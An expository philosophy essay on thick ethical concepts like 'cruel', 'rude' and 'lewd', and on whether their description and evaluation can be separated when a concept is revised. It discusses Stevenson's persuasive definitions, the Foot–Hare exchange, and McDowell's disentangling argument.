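# Whether the evaluative and descriptive content of thick concepts can be separated when the concept is revised

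## What thick concepts are and what it means to revise one

In moral philosophy, a thick concept is one that normally both describes and evaluates, such as *cruel*, *courageous*, *selfish* or *lewd*. A person who calls an act selfish criticises it and also says that the agent put their own interests ahead of other people's. Many bad acts don't fit that description, so they aren't selfish. Thin concepts, such as *good*, *bad*, *wrong* and *ought*, evaluate with little or no description. If a woman says that her brother did something wrong last night, her listener learns her opinion of it but almost nothing about what happened, whereas calling it cruel would give the listener some idea of what he did.

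People revise their concepts as they learn new facts, redraw boundaries and lose old convictions. When the list of things that count as cruel changes, does the blame then apply to everything on the new list, and if so, why? The answer depends partly on whether the concept's description and evaluation are two things or one, which philosophers have debated since the mid-twentieth century.

### Where the labels come from

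The word "thick" came to ethics from anthropology. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, Clifford Geertz (1973) borrowed the phrase "thick description" from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, along with Ryle's example. Two boys each briefly shut one eye, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both. A thin description mentions only the eyelids, while a thick one adds the intention, the audience and the shared code that make the movement a wink. Geertz reports that Ryle also held that the winker performs a single action, rather than moving his eyelid and also winking.

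Bernard Williams added praise and blame when he wrote of "thick ethical concepts" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His examples included treachery, brutality and courage, which "seem to express a union of fact and value". He called such concepts world-guided, because whether somebody acted brutally depends on what they did, and people who have learned the concept can often agree about a new case. He also called them action-guiding, because an act's brutality often gives someone a reason not to do it, though other reasons may outweigh that one. Culture is the link with Geertz. Pekka Väyrynen notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* that many thick concepts incorporate the outlook of a particular society, as *chaste* does with a certain sexual morality.

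Simon Kirchin points out in *Thick Evaluation* (2017) that the phrase "thin concept" never occurs in Williams's book, where Williams wrote of "the most abstract concepts" instead. The distinction is older than the labels. Brent Kyle, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* (2016), traces it to R. M. Hare, who in 1952 separated words that are primarily evaluative, like "good", from words that are only secondarily evaluative.

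### Words, concepts and some other terms

A concept is roughly what a word expresses, but words and concepts don't match one to one. "Bank" can express the concept of a river's edge or that of a financial institution, and "fine", "good" and "great" can all express the same bare approval.

Philosophers haven't settled what a concept is beyond that, and the answer affects what revising one could amount to. Denis Kazankov (2025), in *On What Matters in Assessing Concepts*, lists several candidates: words, building blocks of thought, bodies of information that people keep about a category, and abstract objects. Abstract objects can't change, so on that view a community can only change which concept its word expresses. Cyrill Mamin (2025), in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, starts from a view with a similar result, on which concepts are ways of thinking and changing one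 means replacing it. In the loose sense that matters for most of what follows, a community revises the concept *cruel* when it changes how it uses "cruel" to sort and judge things, whether this alters the old concept or puts a new one under the old name.

The *extension* of a concept is the set of things to which it correctly applies. This can differ from the set of things people apply it to, since people can be wrong about what is cruel. The *descriptive content* of a thick concept is the part of what it conveys that a speaker could state in wholly non-evaluative words. Kirchin warns against confusing this with a broader sense of "descriptive", in which any word that aims to pick out some feature of the world describes it. On many views, "cruel" and even "good" are descriptive in that broader sense. Nobody has a tidy test for which words are non-evaluative. "Square", "wombat" and "unequal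 in income" clearly are, "painful" plausibly is, and "honest" could go either way.

*Valence*, which Väyrynen (2011) calls "evaluative valence" in *Thick Concepts and Variability*, is the direction of an evaluation, positive or negative. "Courageous" normally has a positive valence and "lewd" a negative one. Many people reject the sexual morality behind "lewd" and see nothing bad in what it condemns. For them it is an *objectionable* thick concept, one whose built-in or customary evaluation they refuse to share. Atheists may feel the same about "blasphemous".

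A thick concept can involve two kinds of evaluation. A *global evaluation* covers everything a thick word applies to, such as the approval normally expressed by calling an act "courageous". An *embedded evaluation* is part of the conditions for applying the word. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed in 2009 that a courageous act involves accepting harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm. Judging whether an act meets this condition requires some view about which goals are good. So someone who stopped admiring courage would drop the global evaluation but, on this analysis, would still have to evaluate goals to say who was courageous. Philosophers who ask whether the evaluation can be separated from a thick concept usually mean the global one.

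### Four kinds of revision

"Revising a thick concept" can mean at least four things: correction, redefinition, revaluation and abandonment. These names are labels of convenience, because the literature has no agreed ones. The concept *cruel* can be revised in all four ways.

Väyrynen mentions "taking enjoyment in causing others to suffer" as the general sort of non-evaluative feature that goes with *cruel*. Suppose a town counts an act as cruel when somebody does it for fun and it makes another creature suffer. This criterion is crude, since a loud party that torments the neighbours would meet it, but it is simple enough that anyone can see when it changes.

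**Correction** changes what people apply a concept to because they learn new facts, while the criterion stays the same. Suppose children on a town's beach pull the legs off crabs for fun, and nobody calls the game cruel because everyone believes that crabs feel nothing. Then the townspeople learn that crabs feel pain, and they begin to call it cruel. The concept's extension hasn't changed either, because if crabs feel pain, the game was cruel all along. The townspeople already condemned hurting creatures for fun, so they seem to need no further reason to condemn the crab game. Someone might still reply that a crab's pain doesn't matter. That person is either narrowing the criterion to creatures that count, without saying so, or giving up some of the blame, and we can't tell which from the discovery about crabs alone.

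**Redefinition.** A man goes on holiday and leaves his dog chained up without water. He never thinks about the dog's thirst, so he takes no pleasure in it, and by the town's criterion he isn't cruel. The townspeople then change the criterion to include neglect of an animal in one's care, and they intend "cruel" to condemn as strongly as before. This time the word's extension really has grown, and it is much less clear why the blame should follow. There is a reason for it to follow if people hated the suffering, since the owner caused as much as the children did, but not if they hated the enjoyment of another's suffering, since he felt none. People might also hear "cruel" as condemnation whatever it applies to, at least for a while, or the condemnation might weaken once the word covers carelessness as well as sadism. These possibilities give different answers about what carries the evaluation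 over, and most of the difficulty about revision lies in cases like this one.

A critic could also dispute whether the town has redefined anything. English speakers already talk about cruel indifference, so perhaps neglect was always cruel and the town had merely written down a bad definition. The change would then look more like a correction, though of a theory about the concept and not of a belief about dogs. To tell a redefinition from a correction, we need to know what the criteria were beforehand, and people who share a word often disagree about that.

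In **revaluation**, the criterion stays the same but the attitude changes. The townspeople still use "cruel" for hurting creatures for fun, but they no longer think there is anything bad about it. This is far-fetched for *cruel*, but similar changes are ordinary for other concepts. For example, a believer in unrestrained markets may decide that selfishness is harmless or even useful, and still call the same acts selfish.

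Revaluation changes a concept's normal evaluation, whereas an unusual use on a single occasion does not. Hare imagined somebody for whom the cruelty of an act was "just what made it such fun", and Simon Blackburn observed that "frugal", usually a compliment, becomes a criticism of a person whose job is to entertain guests. Philosophers disagree about how to explain such uses, but "cruel" is still normally a criticism and "frugal" a compliment.

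**Abandonment.** Finally, the townspeople might stop using the word. People who find "lewd" objectionable typically do this, and Väyrynen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speaks of shelving a concept that no longer suits one's view of the world. Williams went further and held that reflection tends to displace traditional concepts altogether. People can drop a word and still keep the judgment. Without the word "cruel", the townspeople could still say that the children hurt the crabs for fun and that this was wrong. They would then have a description and a separate thin evaluation, and philosophers dispute whether the two together amount to what "cruel" used to express.

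Kazankov treats abandonment as a separate topic and asks when an expression is so defective that its users would do better to stop using it. One common argument for giving up a word is that it doesn't refer to what its users, on reflection, want it to refer to. Kazankov accepts this argument only under fairly demanding conditions. When those conditions aren't met, the obvious alternative is to redefine the word.

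Real changes are often mixed. A campaign against neglect might bring new evidence about how animals suffer, a wider criterion and a harsher attitude together, and the participants may not notice which of these is persuading people.

### Three questions about pulling them apart

"Can the evaluation and the description be pulled apart?" sounds like one question, but philosophers have used it for at least three.

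One question, about extension, is whether someone could give a wholly non-evaluative description that picks out exactly the things a thick concept covers. *Descriptive Equivalence* is the thesis that someone could do this for every thick concept. *Shapelessness* is a more sweeping thesis on the opposite side, that the things an evaluative concept covers share no real similarity that anyone could state without evaluating.

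Another question is whether the evaluation is part of the word's meaning. When a speaker condemns a dance by calling it lewd, the condemnation may belong to what "lewd" means, or people may merely tend to use the word for condemning. Väyrynen calls this the "location question". Answering the question about extension doesn't answer it. Suppose "lewd" turned out to apply to all overt sexual displays and to nothing else. A neutral description would then have the same extension, but the condemnation could still come from either the meaning of "lewd" or the custom of using it to condemn.

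The remaining question, and the one revision raises most directly, is whether the evaluation can persist over time while the extension or the criteria change. An outsider might have a perfect neutral description of everything the town calls cruel today. Once the town adds neglect to its criterion, that description is out of date, and it never included any information about whether the blame would extend to forgetful dog owners. Answering the question about meaning doesn't settle this either. A customary association can outlast several changes in what a word covers or fade within a generation, and a word can lose an evaluation that was once part of its meaning, since meanings also change.

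The main dispute in the literature is between two theses. According to *Separability*, the evaluative and descriptive aspects of a thick concept are distinct components that a person could, at least in principle, tell apart. According to *Inseparability*, a thick concept is a single evaluative concept with no such components, even though it conveys a good deal of information about the things it applies to. Kirchin calls the two camps separationists and nonseparationists. Views vary within each camp, and separationists in particular disagree about what the components are and how they fit together.

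Neither thesis covers how concepts change over time. The labels *redefinition* and *revaluation* describe attempts to change one component of a concept while keeping the other fixed. Such attempts can fail, so the labels don't favour Separability. A defender of Inseparability can agree that the town tried to widen *cruel* and keep the blame, but argue that it ended up with a different concept under the old word. A defender of Separability has to explain why the blame would stay when the criterion changes, even if the blame is a separate part of *cruel*, because distinct components can still change together.

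## Redefining a word while keeping its approval or blame

When the imagined townspeople widened "cruel" to cover the man who left his dog without water, people might still have heard the word as condemnation, whatever it applied to. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson built a theory around that possibility in a 1938 essay. He thought that a word can keep its praise or blame even when what it describes changes, and that people constantly exploit this.

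### Descriptive and emotive meaning

Emotivists such as Stevenson hold that people use moral words much as they use exclamations and commands, to express attitudes such as approval (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Charles Leslie Stevenson*). Stevenson thought most moral words have two kinds of meaning. The descriptive meaning, which he called "conceptual" in 1938, is the information a speaker gives about the thing. The emotive meaning is the word's tendency to produce feelings in people (summarized in Macagno and Walton 2008, *Persuasive Definitions*). For example, "elderly maid" and "old spinster" could both describe the same woman of fifty-nine, but the second phrase encourages contempt.

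A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning and leaves its emotive meaning roughly as it was. The speaker offers it, knowingly or not, to change what people favour or oppose. Stevenson's main example is "culture", which he set in an invented community to avoid the complications of real history.

In this community, "a cultured person" at first meant only someone widely read and acquainted with the arts. People came to admire these qualities and began to say "culture" in an admiring tone. Eventually the word pleased them directly, because it reminded them of the smiles and tones of voice that usually accompanied it. Anyone introducing a public speaker would call him "a man of culture" and never "a man widely read and acquainted with the arts", though the two phrases gave the same information.

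The descriptive meaning of "cultured" then became vague. The word was such a strong compliment that people applied it to anyone they admired who had some of the right qualities, until nobody was sure whether a cultured person had to know about the arts. Now a man who values reading and museum visits only as far as they develop imaginative sensitivity announces that this sensitivity is the "real" or "true" meaning of "culture", although nobody has used the word in quite that sense before. If his neighbours accept his definition, they admire wide reading less and sensitivity more. They call different people cultured and admire those people instead, though he hasn't given anyone a reason to admire them.

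According to Stevenson, the admiration arose because of the word's old description but became so well established that it could last without it. Because the word is vague, a small shift in its meaning also seems natural, so hearers don't notice that somebody is influencing them and don't resist. Afterwards their own habits of speech keep the change in place. Stevenson took the words "real" and "true" to be the usual signs of such a redefinition. He quoted a character in Aldous Huxley's *Eyeless in Gaza* who mocks brewers for praising "true temperance", meaning claret at every meal and several whiskies afterwards.

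Stevenson didn't think this always works. He wrote that persuasion seldom succeeds unless the hearers are already about to change their attitudes, and that an abrupt change of meaning can reveal the attempt to persuade them. Spinoza used the name "God" for the single substance of which he thought everything is a part or aspect. Stevenson read this as an attempt to turn people's wonder and humility towards a worthier object. But the orthodox saw that Spinoza's God had little in common with theirs except the feelings that went with the name, and for a long time they called him an atheist.

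Redefinition is also limited by where a word's emotive meaning comes from. Macagno and Walton point out that, for Stevenson, some words have an emotive meaning because people already value or despise what the words refer to, while other words have one independently. "Democracy" is a mixed case. If the townspeople recoil at "cruel" only because they hate what the children did to the crabs, calling the forgetful dog owner cruel will make them recoil from him only if they hate what he did as well. If they recoil at the word itself out of long habit, they will also recoil when somebody applies it to him, at least for a while.

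### Keeping the description and changing the attitude

The man who valued sensitivity could instead have said that culture is only fool's gold and that imaginative sensitivity is the true metal. "Culture" would then still mean wide reading and acquaintance with the arts, but it would begin to sound like a criticism. Stevenson described this device in 1938 but didn't count it as a definition. Andrew Aberdein (1997) notes in *Persuasive Definition* that by 1944 Stevenson was calling it "persuasive quasi-definition". His example in the later work was "blackguard", which a speaker might explain as meaning a most interesting person who doesn't keep within the narrow limits of virtue. The speaker still applies the word to the same people but uses it to praise them.

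A persuasive definition is therefore an attempt at redefinition, and a quasi-definition is an attempt at revaluation. They can serve the same purpose, since either would lower people's opinion of mere reading and raise their opinion of sensitivity. They can also interfere with each other, and Stevenson found a case of this in Plato's *Republic*. Socrates spends much of the first book arguing with Thrasymachus about whether justice is a virtue, then scolds himself for doing so before finding out what justice is. Stevenson thought the argument was necessary because Thrasymachus was making "justice" sound contemptible, and if he had succeeded, a definition of it would have recommended nothing to anybody. On his reading, Socrates had to keep the word's favorable sense before he could use it in the fourth book, where he defines justice in the state as each class doing its own work.

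### Which part of the word holds firm?

Hare's distinction in *The Language of Morals* between primarily evaluative words, such as "good", and secondarily evaluative ones helps show when redefinition should work. A reformer can call a new way of life good, and use the commendation to shift people's standards, without being accused of misusing the word. "Industrious" is only secondarily evaluative. It is normally a compliment, but its descriptive meaning is more fixed than its praise. Someone who thinks hard work is overrated can still call hard workers industrious, but someone who says that truly industrious people sleep most of the day will sound confused.

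Brent Kyle reports in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Hare later identified the secondarily evaluative words with the thick ones. If Hare was right, speakers should revalue thick words fairly easily but resist redefining them. The forgetful dog owner's neighbours would call him careless, not cruel, though they might agree that what he did was as bad as cruelty.

This seems to conflict with Stevenson's story, in which "culture" kept its praise and lost its description, but a word can change category. "Culture" began as an almost pure description, and by the time someone redefined it, people were surer of the praise than of the description. On this reading, how well the blame in "cruel" would survive a new criterion depends on the word's recent history, so a philosopher can't work it out by analyzing the concept.

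The "culture" story is also fiction, so it shows how approval could outlast a description but not how often it does. Stevenson's real examples are brief, and the evidence they give is a little mixed. One comes from the philologist Hanns Oertel, who observed that the Latin *amica*, a woman friend, became a polite word for a concubine. Stevenson thought the word made concubines seem less contemptible because it had kept "part of its old laudatory emotive meaning", which suggests that some of the approval had been lost.

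### Is the approval justified or only a habit?

If Stevenson is right about the mechanism, it explains why the admiration moves to people with imaginative sensitivity, but it doesn't show that they deserve it. The community came to admire people for their reading and their familiarity with the arts, and its members may never have considered whether sensitivity was worth as much.

Stevenson accepted this. He insisted on separating persuasion from proof, but he didn't despise persuasion, and he thought some disputes leave people with nothing else. Suppose a man and a woman are arguing about whether a law is just. He uses "just" for laws with consequences A and B, and she uses it for laws with B and C. They find out that the law leads to A and B but not to C. He can now truly call it just in his sense, and she can truly deny that it is just in hers, yet they still disagree because he is for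 the law and she is against it. They will probably go on to argue about the "true" meaning of "just". More facts may help, since she may drop C from her definition if she learns that it has further effects she dislikes. But they might know every relevant fact and still favour different things, and then, Stevenson held, only exhortation could bring them together.

Macagno and Walton (2008), in *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions*, think that this stops short of a full explanation. They object that if emotive meaning were just a word's effect on hearers, it would vary from one hearer to the next, because the same word affects people differently. They propose that the persuasion comes from two arguments that the speaker leaves unstated. For "culture", the first, an argument from classification, might be that this woman is cultured because she is imaginatively sensitive and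 anyone who is imaginatively sensitive is cultured. The second, an argument from values, is that she deserves admiration because culture is admirable.

Once somebody spells these claims out, a listener can deny that sensitivity makes a person cultured, or accept the new definition and ask whether culture *in that sense* is admirable. The second challenge is the important one for revision. Everybody agreed that culture was admirable when "culture" meant knowledge of books and the arts. The sentence "culture is admirable" now means something different, so the old agreement is no evidence for it.

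The old usage also needs defending. In a later version of the example, Stevenson imagined two people discussing a friend. One says that the friend lacks culture because he has little education and few literary references, and the other replies that his imagination and originality show a far deeper culture. Stevenson treated only the second speaker as giving a persuasive definition. In ICAR's *Definition (4)*, an entry from a French linguistics laboratory, Christian Plantin objects that the first speaker is also relying on a definition and trying just as hard to influence the other, and that his definition differs only in having tradition behind it.

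Aberdein treats a persuasive definition, which redefines a word but keeps its praise, as a promissory note for an argument. To use one fairly, the speaker has to make clear which theory the new definition comes from and explain why the old word should go with it. If hearers don't know about the theory, the definition can only mislead them. He thinks Gandhi's definition of victory, which requires that the defeated not hate the victor, passes this test because it suggests how an argument for it might go. He also looks for some core meaning that the redefinition preserves, as astronomers could say they were still talking about the planets after Copernicus. In the town's case, a campaigner could give a reason to extend the blame by saying that a thirsty dog suffers just as much whether or not its owner enjoys it. If she only said that "true cruelty" includes neglect, she would be relying on people's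 habit of condemning whatever is called cruel.

Stevenson's account doesn't require emotivism. Aberdein restates it using Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's sense, which helps determine whether sentences containing it are true, and its tone, which doesn't. In his Spanish introduction to the 1938 essay, Alberto Oya says the analysis requires only that a word can keep its approval or blame when its factual meaning changes. That is a substantial assumption, and Philippa Foot gave a reason to doubt it.

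### Foot on "rude"

Stevenson and Hare both allowed that two people could agree on all the facts about an action while one condemned it and the other didn't. In *Moral Arguments*, Philippa Foot (1958) used the word "rude" to argue against this idea. She said that the word expresses mild condemnation and that people can use it correctly only for behaviour that "causes offence by indicating lack of respect". O will stand for the claim that behaviour fits this description, and R for the claim that it is rude.

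Foot thought that nobody could accept O and deny R. If someone tried, we would ask him what sort of behaviour would be rude. Suppose he answered that walking slowly up to a front door is rude, and that he didn't mean that it offends anybody. He might say "I think this rude", but he wouldn't be thinking it rude, just as someone who says he is sitting on a pile of hay, and gives the four wooden legs of his seat as evidence, isn't thinking that he is sitting on hay. Foot concluded that R follows from O. Since O only describes and R evaluates, this means that an evaluation can follow from a plain description, and that anyone who accepts the description must accept the evaluation, whether or not he feels any disapproval.

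On Stevenson's theory, a man who calls it "rude" to walk slowly up to a front door has redefined the word and kept its blame. Foot argued that he can't keep the blame, because condemning something as rude involves believing that it gives offence. He can scold children for walking slowly, but he can't apologise for his own slow walking in the way people apologise for rudeness, since he would have to admit that it had offended nobody. If she is right, the blame in a thick word can't be transferred to just any new list of behaviours, however strong the habit of using the word to blame.

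Her account still allows the list to change. Foot says that a man who keeps his hat on in someone else's house shows disrespect only by convention. If the convention lapsed, keeping the hat on would no longer be rude, and if some new gesture came to show disrespect, that gesture would be. People would condemn the new gesture on the same ground as the old one. This explains how a word's extension can change while its criterion stays fixed. The dog owner is harder to place, because the town changed the criterion itself, though less drastically than the man at the front door did. The owner made an animal suffer and could sincerely apologise for that. Foot's argument doesn't establish how far a criterion can change before people are using a different concept, which is a question for a later section.

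### The same argument with "lewd"

Hare replied in 1963 by applying Foot's inference to an ethnic slur. As Kyle sets it out, if "rude" follows from O, then a slur for Germans should follow from the fact that somebody is a native of Germany. The slur expresses contempt, so anyone who accepted that fact would have to despise the person, which is absurd.

Some philosophers doubt that slurs evaluate in the same way as thick words. Matti Eklund (2011), in *What are Thick Concepts?*, avoids the problem by using "lewd", with a description that he admits is much too simple:

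1. The dance is an overt sexual display.
2. So the dance is lewd.
3. So the dance is bad in some way.

If the meanings of the words guarantee both steps, they also guarantee that (3) follows from (1). But a woman who sees nothing wrong with sexual display can accept (1) and reject (3) without contradicting herself. So either the description isn't enough to make the dance lewd, or a dance can be lewd without being bad in any way.

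Hare thought the attitude could be separated from the description. A person who doesn't share the contempt in the slur can say "German" instead. English rarely has a neutral equivalent for a thick word, but Hare thought one was possible, and that speakers already improvise with scare quotes or tone of voice. The woman at the dance would then have to agree at most that it was "lewd" in a neutral sense, and someone who rejected etiquette could likewise accept "rude" only in a neutral sense.

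Kyle and, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Väyrynen both consider a reply on Foot's behalf. A man who hates the word "prune" may insist on saying "dried plum", but the thing is still a prune. Likewise, the woman's refusal to say "lewd" doesn't make it false that the dance is lewd. Both cite Foot's page for the comparison, but there she used prunes as a contrast. She wrote that a person who admits O and won't assert R is *not* like someone who fusses about prunes, because he may be rejecting a whole practice of praising and blaming. He would decline to discuss etiquette at all, so no dispute with him over rudeness could begin. Foot denied only that he could join such a dispute, accept O and then reject R.

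This concession considerably weakens her case that moral arguments needn't end in a bare clash of attitudes, because they can now end in one about whether to take part in the practice at all. Eklund agrees with an earlier critic, Marvin Glass, that she lost her nerve, though he thinks she had good reason to. He adds that if the inference were valid, opting out would achieve nothing, since the woman would only be declining to state a truth about the dance. The prune rejoinder has the same problem. It may show that the dance is lewd whatever the woman calls it, but unless "lewd" can be neutral, the dance would then also be bad, and the woman has been given no reason to believe that.

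The "lewd" reply is strong against the claim that a plain description can force an evaluation on somebody, but it gives Stevenson less support. The woman at the dance keeps the description and drops the blame, which is revaluation. In Stevenson's "culture" example, the praise has to stay while the description changes, and the "lewd" case doesn't show that this can happen. Whether linguistic tests can show that the blame lies outside the meaning of such words is a separate question.

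Eklund also doubts that O is a plain description. If it means that the behaviour actually offends someone, it seems to pick out the wrong acts, since a touchy guest can take offence at a harmless remark. If it means that the behaviour would justifiably offend, it does better, but "justifiably" is an evaluation. On that reading, it is easy to see how the blame would carry over to a new list of rude acts. As people changed their minds about which slights justify offence, they would call different things rude, having already judged that those things deserved resentment. But an outsider who did not know what they thought people were entitled to resent could not predict the list.

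## McDowell's argument that description and evaluation cannot be disentangled

The best-known argument against splitting thick concepts, which the philosopher John McDowell gave in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), also involves an outsider who can't predict what a community will call rude. Non-cognitivists, including emotivists such as Stevenson, hold that a moral judgment mainly expresses an attitude and not a belief. As McDowell understood them, they think someone who calls an act cruel detects a feature that the act has regardless of how anyone feels about it, and also reacts to that feature with disapproval. He called separating the feature from the reaction "disentangling", and he doubted that anyone could always do it.

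*Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) explains that McDowell's targets were Hare and J. L. Mackie, who thought that people project values onto a world that contains none. Hare made the neutral feature part of an evaluative word's meaning, while Mackie thought that there had to be such a feature but that the word didn't mean it. McDowell wanted to undermine both views, for thin words as well as thick ones. Williams connected the argument with thick concepts a few years later, and most philosophers have discussed it in that form since.

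### An outsider tries to learn the word

McDowell imagined a fairly close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an observer who studies how its members use the word for it. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, calls this observer Theo and compares him to an extremely detached anthropologist. Theo sees which actions people praise with the word, but he doesn't try to understand why they admire them. If the word just picks out a neutral feature, he should be able to find that feature and use the word as they do. McDowell asked whether it was plausible that an observer could always do this.

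The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a thick concept splits into a non-evaluative description with the same extension and an attitude towards whatever fits it, then an outsider could master the extension without understanding the concept's evaluative point.
2. No outsider could master the extension in that way.
3. So the concept doesn't split into a description with the same extension and an attitude.

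A concept's evaluative point is what people care about when they use it, such as whatever they find hateful in cruelty. To master a concept's extension, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person must be able to apply the word correctly in new cases and recognise their own mistakes with it. McDowell also required the person to predict when others would withhold the word. Someone could memorise every act that a town has called cruel in the last ten years and still not know whether to call the next one cruel.

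Theo doesn't have to share the community's values, though critics have sometimes thought he does. Hare wrote in 1997 that a "hard-bitten person" who didn't esteem kindness could still predict whom others would call kind, by noticing that a new person's qualities closely resembled those the others already esteemed. Blomberg replies that McDowell never denied this. McDowell's outsider fails because he won't try to make sense of the admiration, whereas Hare's hard-bitten person is already thinking about what other people esteem. Hare also assumed that the qualities esteemed in kind people are neutral, which McDowell disputed.

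Williams said that an observer must grasp the evaluative point "imaginatively". An atheist historian can learn to tell which remarks a seventeenth-century congregation would have found blasphemous without thinking that any of them were wrong. But J. E. J. Altham objected in 1986 that if imagination is enough, the historian could introduce a neutral word for the same remarks, which would separate the description from the evaluation. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, answers that the historian would have to return to the believers' outlook for each new remark. Nobody could learn to use the new word without understanding the believers' condemnation, even though the word itself would not express any.

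I think this answer saves premise (2).

It also means conceding that a person can have the skill of classifying without having the attitude, as long as they understand it. The historian, for example, can sort remarks into blasphemous and harmless without condemning any of them.

### Looking for a neutral rule for "cruel"

Suppose Theo is learning the word "cruel". Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes a passage in which Margaret Little gives three examples of acts that might be cruel: kicking a dog, teasing a person who is easily hurt, and forgetting to invite a friend to a party. She contrasts them with the pain of a spinal tap, which isn't cruel. Theo wants a rule that classifies all four cases correctly.

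He starts with "causes pain", which covers the dog, the teasing and the party, but also the spinal tap, in which a doctor pushes a needle into a patient's back to draw fluid.

Defining cruelty as causing pain on purpose correctly excludes the spinal tap, since the doctor wants the fluid and not the pain. But it wrongly excludes the party case, because nobody forgets a guest on purpose. It also wrongly includes a doctor who presses on a sore abdomen to find out where it hurts. She intends to cause pain, but she isn't cruel.

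Theo might then try "causes pain, on purpose or through carelessness, that does the sufferer no good". This handles the party and both doctors. But a woman who gently breaks off an engagement may cause great pain that does the man no good, and most people wouldn't call her cruel. Theo could exclude her by adding "needlessly" or "without a good enough reason", but then he must judge which reasons are good enough, and his rule is no longer neutral. Croom makes the same point about "courageous". A man who slaps the crying babies in a hospital so that he can read in peace shows strength and determination in the face of conflict, but no courage. If we add that the determination must be of an appropriate kind, we have put an evaluation into the definition.

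Adding neutral detail doesn't obviously help, since each new fact can reverse the verdict. In Kirchin's 2010 example, it might be cruel not to share chocolate with a small child who desperately wants it, but kind if the worry is that her teeth will rot. If somebody has just hurt her feelings and she needs comforting, it might be kinder to share it in spite of her teeth. Kirchin thought new details could keep reversing the verdict indefinitely.

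The failure of three rules doesn't prove that every rule would fail, and Theo might succeed with a much longer one. Plenty of English speakers would also call the forgotten invitation thoughtless rather than cruel, and where insiders disagree, it's unclear what Theo was supposed to predict. Insiders can also be wrong. Before the townspeople learned that crabs feel pain, an outsider who already knew could have applied "cruel" correctly to the children's game and mispredicted what everyone in town would say. Väyrynen suggests reading the argument as about cases in which insiders have the extension right.

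So premise (2) rests mostly on an intuition, backed by a long record of failed definitions. Blomberg calls the intuition contestable but puts the burden of proof on Hare, because Hare had to say that *every* thick concept contains a neutral description, while McDowell needed only one counterexample.

### What rule-following adds

A critic might insist that a neutral rule must exist, even if nobody can find it, because otherwise nothing would make it true that the townspeople are applying the same concept each time they call an act cruel. McDowell regarded this demand for a rule as a prejudice, and he used Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to weaken it.

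Croom illustrates the discussion with an example adapted from Saul Kripke. A boy called Jones has correctly solved several addition problems, all with numbers below 57. We say that he has grasped the rule for "plus". But his answers fit "quus" equally well, where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. If he now answers "5" to 67 + 92, sure that he is going on as before, his earlier answers are consistent with that.

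Saying that Jones either had the right rule in mind or didn't leaves open what having it in mind would involve. He can't have had every sum in mind, because there are infinitely many. He might have had a few examples followed by "and so on", but that only means continuing in the same way, and the question was what counts as the same way. A further rule for interpreting "and so on" would itself need interpreting. On Croom's reading, Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule means taking part in a practice, which people learn through training and which depends on their reacting alike. McDowell rejected the picture of rules as rails that run on ahead of us whatever our reactions are. If even the rules of arithmetic depend on shared reactions, it would be odd to demand that the rule for applying "cruel" be independent of them.

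Gerald Lang objected in 2001 that McDowell's argument about rules undercuts the argument about outsiders it was meant to support. According to premise (1), an outsider could master the extension of "cruel" if it had a neutral description. But if past uses never settle how to apply the word to new cases, the outsider might find the right neutral feature and still get the next case wrong. Blomberg agrees, and recommends separating the two arguments. Croom thinks Lang has misread McDowell, who claimed only that the outsider could *in principle* succeed without understanding the evaluation. This doesn't really answer Lang, since he doubted that the outsider could succeed even in principle.

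It works better to compare "cruel" with "square". People do learn "square", whatever Wittgenstein showed about rules, so if "cruel" had a neutral description, Theo should be able to learn it about as well as he learned "square". This comparison saves premise (1), but the considerations about rules then can't support premise (2), because they apply to "square" too, and Theo has no trouble with squares. They remove a reason for thinking that "cruel" must have a neutral rule, but give no reason for thinking that it doesn't have one.

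### How much the argument rules out

Descriptive Equivalence is the claim that every thick concept has a neutral description with the same extension. If it were true, Theo could use the neutral description. If McDowell is right about even one thick concept, Descriptive Equivalence is false. Roberts agrees that the argument defeats accounts like Hare's and Stevenson's, on which speakers apply a word to each case by its neutral meaning and the attitude follows.

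Many philosophers have drawn the larger conclusion that a thick concept has no separate parts. That follows only if Separability entails Descriptive Equivalence, meaning that if a concept has distinct descriptive and evaluative parts, the descriptive part must determine by itself what the concept applies to. It's hard to see why this should be so. Elstein and Hurka's analysis of courage, as accepting harm for the sake of greater goods, keeps the description and the evaluation distinct, but nobody could tell which acts qualify from the description alone. Theo would fail with "courageous", as McDowell predicts, because he had been given only the descriptive part. Separationists can therefore accept that the outsider fails and deny that this counts against them, so nonseparationists such as Kirchin need a further argument.

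Even against Descriptive Equivalence, the argument faces a complication about meaning. All cruel acts might share some neutral feature that is no part of what "cruel" means and that only long investigation would reveal, just as people used the word "water" competently for centuries before chemists discovered that water is H2O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that premise (1) covers this possibility too, since Theo could latch onto the feature by investigating. Premise (2) is therefore true only if he cannot find such a feature by any means, including research.

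### Shapelessness

Roberts offers what she calls a ready explanation for why he would be unable to find such a feature, which is that none exists. A concept's "shape", in her terms, is whatever all the things that fall under it have in common. According to Shapelessness, evaluative concepts have no non-evaluative shape, so all that cruel acts have in common is that they are cruel.

Her own example is "tactful". A guest can show tact by slipping out of a conversation unnoticed, or by staying and drawing attention to himself. Tact often involves politeness, but it can be tactful to interrupt someone rudely if that stops them from making an embarrassing blunder. Context also matters, so the same interruption might be tactful at one dinner and not at another.

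Like most philosophers, McDowell accepted that the evaluative *supervenes* on the non-evaluative, meaning that there can be no evaluative difference without some non-evaluative difference. If one of two acts is cruel and the other isn't, something else about them or their circumstances must differ as well. But he pointed out that this doesn't imply that cruel acts share a non-evaluative feature that sets them apart from other acts. The non-evaluative differences might vary from one pair of acts to the next.

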